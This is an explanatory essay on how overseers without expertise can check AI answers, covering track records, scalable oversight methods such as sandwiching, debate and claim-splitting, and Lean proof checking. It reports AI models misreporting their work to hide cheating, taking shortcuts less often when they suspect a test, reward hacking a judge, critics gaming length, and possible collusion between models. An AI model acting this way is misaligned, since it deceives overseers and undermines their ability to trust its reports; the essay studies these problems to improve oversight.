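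Careless marking can also make a track record look better than it is. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests of whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 would cheat at programming tasks. An automatic grader marked some solutions as cheating, but the model explained them so convincingly that peralice at first suspected the grader was faulty. Closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its code.

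### Where a track record runs out

A model's track record is a guide only to questions like those in it, and small changes to a question can matter. Adding one irrelevant detail lowered models' accuracy on the economics problems described earlier. A council that has tested a model on papers about detectors knows little about how the model will handle papers on dark matter.

According to Goldman, a novice may infer that people trained by a proven expert probably have comparable knowledge. The inference is weaker for a new version of a model, which may behave quite differently from its predecessor. In one of peralice's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 took a forbidden shortcut in 57 percent of attempts and Fable 5.2 in 34 percent, so a user who assumed that the old figure still applied would have been wrong.

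Showing that a model rarely errs takes a very long record of correct answers. 300 answers without an error are good evidence that the error rate is below 1 percent, but equally good evidence of a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A model that errs once in a thousand questions has a 74 percent chance of a perfect score on a 300-question test, and would make about ten mistakes in 10,000 papers.

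The problem is worse when the errors involve rare cases, such as the unknown Einstein whom one of Collins's physicists worried about missing. If one in a hundred papers attacking established physics deserves a full review, as in the earlier example, the council would have to pay specialists to assess about 30,000 papers to find 300 deserving ones for a test. It could use famous papers from the past instead, but the model's training data probably includes how those turned out.

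A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening. Anthropic's own investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to be the most aware of their situation among its recent models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, treating the situation as a test shaped a substantive choice, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. According to the post, Anthropic barely estimates whether these choices made the model look better or worse.

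The shortcut test gives one estimate of the effect. When peralice added a line telling Fable 5.2 that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the share of attempts with a shortcut fell from 34 to 7 percent. With the same line, Fable 5.1's share fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The post calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used one task. If the result holds more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 can recognise as a test would understate how often it takes shortcuts by a factor of about five.

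A model that suspects it is being tested may be more careful or more candid, but the suspicion can't give it knowledge it lacks. A low score on physics questions therefore suggests that the model lacks the knowledge, even if it knew it was being tested, unless it underperformed on purpose. A high score shows that the model can answer such questions, but it may not do so when it thinks nobody is checking. Random checks on the council's ordinary work reduce this uncertainty, because the model can't tell from a particular request whether anyone will check the answer.

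## Checking claims that the overseer cannot judge directly

A random check is useful only if somebody can tell whether the answer is right, and the official at the research council can't. People had this problem long before language models, because they regularly take responsibility for technical work they could not do themselves. How they manage it suggests what an overseer of a model will need.

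### Managers and reviewers

The director of a large scientific project has to make technical decisions in fields they have never done research in. Collins and Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager, argued in 2007 that directors do this by relying on interactional expertise and on "referred" expertise, meaning experience of research in some other field. Sanders had been a particle physicist, and someone with that background knows how big experiments tend to go wrong, even without having built one like LIGO.

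Peer reviewers are in a similar position. A reviewer seldom repeats the experiment and may not have the skill or equipment to do so, but can still ask what else might have produced the result and judge whether the authors' reply is good enough.

According to Next Big Idea Club's *Credible*, line managers who really understand an employee's job create productive workplaces, partly by setting appropriate goals and giving informed feedback. This evidence doesn't distinguish managers who have done the job from those who have only learned to talk about it, so it supports the value of understanding in general but not of fluency in particular.

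Unlike the official, Sanders could consult physicists who disagreed with one another and who would have to work with the detector if they were wrong, and he knew enough to follow their disagreement. A model could give the official a question about power recycling as good as Collins's, and the official could have no idea whether it was serious. An overseer may therefore need interactional expertise as much as the model does.

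In AI safety, "scalable oversight" refers to methods meant to let people supervise models on questions those people could not answer unaided. These methods differ widely in how much they reduce what the overseer has to know.

### Sandwiching

Sandwiching tests a way of working with a model before anybody relies on it. The name refers to the model's position between people who know less than it does and experts who know more. The council could run such a test like this:

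1. Gravitational-wave physicists sort a batch of recent papers into those worth a full review and those not, and keep their verdicts private.
2. Officials who don't know the field sort the same papers with a model's help. They may question the model however they like but may not consult a physicist.
3. The council compares the two sets of verdicts.

If the verdicts agree closely enough, officials can use the same procedure on similar papers without a physicist. The officials need almost no expertise, but specialists have to supply the verdicts, and their mistakes then count as right answers.

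Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early sandwiching experiment in 2022, in which people who chatted with an unreliable model answered questions better than either the model alone or unaided people. The trial with novices in a biology laboratory had a similar design but measured success at the bench instead of using experts' marks, and the models made no clear difference. A good result in one field is therefore no reason to skip the test in another. Sandwiching also can't be used on questions that no specialist can answer, because nobody could mark the results.

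### Debate

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. They exchange arguments and replies for a fixed number of rounds, and then the judge picks a winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that a capable opponent would expose a false answer and so make honesty the winning strategy.

By 2024 the evidence on debate was mixed. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found weaker benefits when the judge had the same information as the debaters. The official's situation is more like the second case, because the official has the whole paper and lacks only the ability to evaluate it.

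Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) reported a more recent test in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn. The researchers aimed for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. The table shows how many judges chose the true statement.

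| What the judges read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, followed by a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, followed by a weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| One model arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvements in the first and third rows are statistically significant, and the other two changes are not. Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but it didn't make the judges reliable. The figures in the first row are consistent with 92 judges, which would put their accuracy after the debate between about 47 and 68 percent, a range that includes the 50 percent expected from guessing. The judges who heard only one model also started from a higher score. If that group had about 80 judges, as its percentages suggest, chance could explain the gap between the two groups' final scores of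 57.6 and 48.8 percent.

Debate had no consistent effect on the accuracy of model judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that fall could be due to chance.

Debate may be more useful in training than in settling single questions. When a weaker model judges a stronger one during training, the stronger one learns to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, and the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without, compared with 77.3 percent when an answer key replaced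 the judge.

However, the critic's objections had to be limited to at most 150 words. In early trials without a limit, it wrote longer and longer objections until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The limit prevented this but left the critic less room to explain its objections. A human overseer who mistakes a long, detailed objection for a sound one has the same weakness.

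*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well oversight works as the gap in ability grows. Models played four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent that is usually stronger, and the researchers rated them on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. They then calculated how likely oversight is to succeed when a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which in turn oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so three steps that each succeed 90 percent of the time give a 73 percent chance overall.

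When the system being overseen was 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent in the other three games, one of which involved finding malicious code. These rates fell further for stronger systems. Debate's higher rate may partly reflect chance, since a judge who guesses between two sides will be right half the time. More encouragingly, on most sets of questions, judges with more general ability did better, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at misleading them.

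### A single critique

Much of a debate may be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was right. Removing all the rounds of argument after the critique made no measurable difference.

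The table shows how much the full debate improved the judge's score compared with hearing only the first model defend its answer. The score, out of 100, averages how well the judge recognises right answers and wrong ones.

| Model that answered and criticized | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | +14.0 |
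| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

In the top three rows, the judge improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5 percent of the puzzles itself, so a critique can help a judge assess work far beyond its own ability.

Elasky and his co-authors identify two conditions for this. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge has to check the critic's points rather than accept them on trust. Neither condition held in the bottom two rows, where the judges did less checking of their own after receiving a critic's points.

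The overseer's own expertise matters when judging critiques. An overseer can sometimes check a critique of a program just by trying the input that supposedly breaks it. But if a critic objects that a paper on detectors has ignored a source of noise, the official has to know what would count as an answer. The study also leaves open whether critiques help as much with scientific arguments, because it used only five pairs of models and tasks that a program could mark. Earlier work that Elasky and colleagues summarize found that critics sometimes invent problems, and that larger models write better critiques but also produce answers that are harder to criticize.

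A critic that shares the first model's mistake will agree with it. Forcing the critic to disagree avoids this, but the critic will then object to right answers too. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which had models question one another before accepting an answer, warns that the results can even favor the wrong answer if the questioner is outside its field or the two models collude.

### Splitting a claim into parts

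An overseer who can't judge a whole argument may still be able to judge one small piece of it. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give an example from social science. Everyone agrees in advance to accept a statistical assumption if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. One model then claims that two thirds of the papers do. If the assumption fails this test, at most half of them really do, so at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones that the model listed falsely. An opponent who picks a paper at random from the list will find a false one with a probability of at least

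**(2/3 − 1/2) ÷ 2/3 = 1/4.**

Eleven such picks would expose the lie about 96 percent of the time, regardless of the number of papers. But if the model claimed support from only 50 of 99 papers, one false entry could reverse the result, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. Li and his co-authors let the opponent win by showing that an argument is this fragile.

The parts may need splitting again. Suppose a claim is split into 99 parts, each part into 99 more, and each of those into 99 small claims. Checking them all would mean judging nearly a million. If the opponent has a one-in-four chance of choosing a false part at each level, a single pass through the three levels reaches a false small claim one time in 64. About 190 passes give a 95 percent chance of finding one. A person has to judge only the small claim at the end of each pass.

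This can fail when there is a flaw that nobody can locate. A dishonest model may divide an easy question into many hard ones, so that its opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but can't say which step is to blame. This happened in practice in experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a different set of rules:

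1. The prover splits its claim into parts.
2. The estimator gives each part a probability of being true. It doesn't have to find a flaw.
3. The prover picks a part where it says the probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there.

If neither model can find the flaw, the prover loses, because the estimator can give many of the parts low probabilities and the prover can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

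These rules also make some correct arguments lose. If a proof has 100 steps that must all hold, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of being right, the conclusion has only a 37 percent chance. A careful expert may know that every step is sound, but under the rules this proof can't be distinguished from one with a hidden mistake. An earlier version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own work had such a mistake in its main theorem, which relied on a faulty definition of how fragile an argument may be. Three of the current authors found and corrected the error.

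Splitting a claim into parts also doesn't reveal a missing part. A 1971 article on the TEA laser could have passed a check of every sentence and still left out the length of the wire. Li and colleagues mention a similar problem in social science, where a researcher shouldn't calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then pick the most surprising one to analyse. A project's instructions may not mention this rule, and an overseer who doesn't know it could confirm that every number in the paper is correct and still accept a misleading result.

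Even an agreement to count published papers depends on some inside knowledge, because Joseph Weber's 1996 paper counts as much as any other unless somebody knows that the field disregarded it. The theory of debate assumes that the debaters can consult human judgement at the end, so it can't help a judge who doesn't know what a specialist would ask.

### What a proof checker settles

Formal proof is the extreme case of splitting, because a program can check every step. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, likens a mathematician using Lean to a program manager, who sets a project's architecture while people around the world fill in the holes. The manager has to get the architecture right but doesn't have to understand what goes into each hole.

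Axiom, a company that builds such tools, uses a typical procedure. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), a researcher enters a problem in ordinary language, and the company's model translates it into Lean and develops a proof. A separate program verifies each step, and then mathematicians write an explanation. Any mathematician can now do something similar. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how to verify one's own results with a subscription to a leading AI model.

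If the model mistranslates the problem, the checker may certify a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is 3 or more. Stating this in Lean for all "natural numbers" makes it false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

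A mistake that makes a theorem's statement false is harmless, since nobody can prove it, but a mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. For example, no even prime is greater than 2, so if a theorem begins "for every even prime number greater than 2", a proof of almost anything about those numbers will pass.

Buzzard recommends asking four questions about a proof in Lean, especially one written by AI, which Torres summarizes:

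- Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks the steps?

A person who reads Lean can often answer the first question in minutes, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture recently needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions that weren't yet in Mathlib, Lean's main library, whose contents experts check by hand. Axiom's version of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it, presumably because most mistakes in the definitions would have made the statement false.

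OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 shows why the first question matters. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, adds that the company revised another 14 manuscripts, with changes that included repairs to proofs and corrected statements.

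An overseer can't trust a manuscript just because it comes with code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not even state the paper's main result. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but someone who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did. When Buzzard wrote in November, nobody had systematically put the four questions to the whole collection, though he had no reason to expect failures.

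Answering the other questions takes equipment and care. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and finished only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The kernel needs care because AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers in 2026. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless somebody had asked it to, but Lean's developers wanted to rule out the possibility.

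*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean now comes with several checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent. Another is con-leche translated into a different programming language, so a fault in one language's tools is unlikely to affect both. Developers can deliberately give these checkers different weaknesses, which they can't do with a panel of language models, so agreement between the checkers is much better evidence than agreement between the models.

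A proof checker cannot determine whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning. Lean's reference manual leaves that judgment to the reader, who also has to trust the people who wrote any imported libraries.

### A theorem with a checked proof

Suppose a mathematician wants to build on the Riemann hypothesis and has to decide whether to accept the proof that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The mathematician should defer, because the answers to Buzzard's four questions are all favourable.

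The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, so the proof's author could not have adjusted it to make it easier to prove. Dozens of people compiled the code, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved this theorem. Several checkers then accepted the proof. Claude had written one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision, so that checker came from the same model as the proof, but others did not.

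The mathematician could also consult Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Rubinstein repeated the main checks on university computers, found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and explains why the formal statements express the intended mathematics. None of this requires the mathematician to follow the proof, but someone who wants to adapt its method to another problem does need to follow it and should consult a specialist. Rubinstein's own guide, a 265-page draft, still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

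For Lech's conjecture, by contrast, the mathematician can accept the corollary but should treat the main theorem like any other unchecked manuscript, and either ask an algebraist or wait for code that states the full result.

### A diagnosis for a real patient

A 60-year-old man arrives at a hospital with sudden, severe chest pain. The doctor enters the findings into a model and gets the answer that the man is probably having a heart attack. A tear in the wall of the aorta, the main artery from the heart, can cause similar pain. Drugs that thin the blood or dissolve clots help many people with heart attacks but can kill someone with a torn aorta.

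The doctor should check before acting on the answer. In the simulated emergency cases described earlier, one in five of the AI system's diagnoses was wrong, even though the simulation supplied the findings the system requested. At that error rate, a check that catches only half the mistakes is worth making whenever a mistake would do more than ten times as much harm as the check. Here a mistake could be fatal, and the most useful early check, comparing blood pressure in the two arms, takes a minute. A large difference suggests a tear, though equal pressures don't rule one out.

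The model can't use that difference if nobody has measured the second arm. A second model working from the same notes wouldn't help, because even with completely independent training it would make the same mistake when the same finding was missing. The doctor should therefore ask the model which findings would change its answer, and then check the patient for them.

If the findings conflict, or if the treatment would be dangerous under the other diagnosis, the doctor should call a cardiologist and arrange a scan. The cardiologist can examine the patient and may notice something nobody thought to write down. Ignoring the model would also be a mistake, since the physicians in the simulation did worse than the AI system. If the model suggests a rare disease that a cheap, harmless blood test could rule out, the doctor can order the test.

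### A fringe paper

The official still has the paper on detectors and the model's verdict that it doesn't deserve a full review. No program can check this verdict, and splitting the paper into claims would mostly produce physics claims the official can't judge. A debate might help a little, but the official would have to decide which objections were serious.

Until the council has tested the model on new papers, the official should ask a practising specialist. The official only needs a reply to a short email asking whether the specialist would read the paper and, if not, why, not a full review. Collins got ten such replies about the fringe paper. The specialist has to work on gravitational waves, because an experienced physicist from another field found nothing obviously wrong with that paper's author.

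If the model does well in a sandwiching test, the council can defer to most of its rejections. A specialist should still look briefly at every paper the model recommends before the council pays for a full review, because most of the recommendations in the earlier example of 10,000 papers were wrong.

The rejections are harder to check. The model in that example rejected 9,410 papers, of which five deserved a review. A random sample of 300 rejections would have only about a 15 percent chance of including any of the five. Random checks would show whether the model had become much worse, but they would probably miss the few papers it wrongly rejected.

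The council could reduce the risk of rejecting a good paper by having a second model argue for each rejected paper. If the second model makes a specific technical point that the first can't answer, the official can forward that point to a physicist without understanding it. This would miss any good paper that both models misjudged in the same way, so the council should also forward some rejected papers by authors with a strong record in the field. Weber's 1996 paper would have qualified. A specialist would probably have advised against reviewing it, but could have told the official why.
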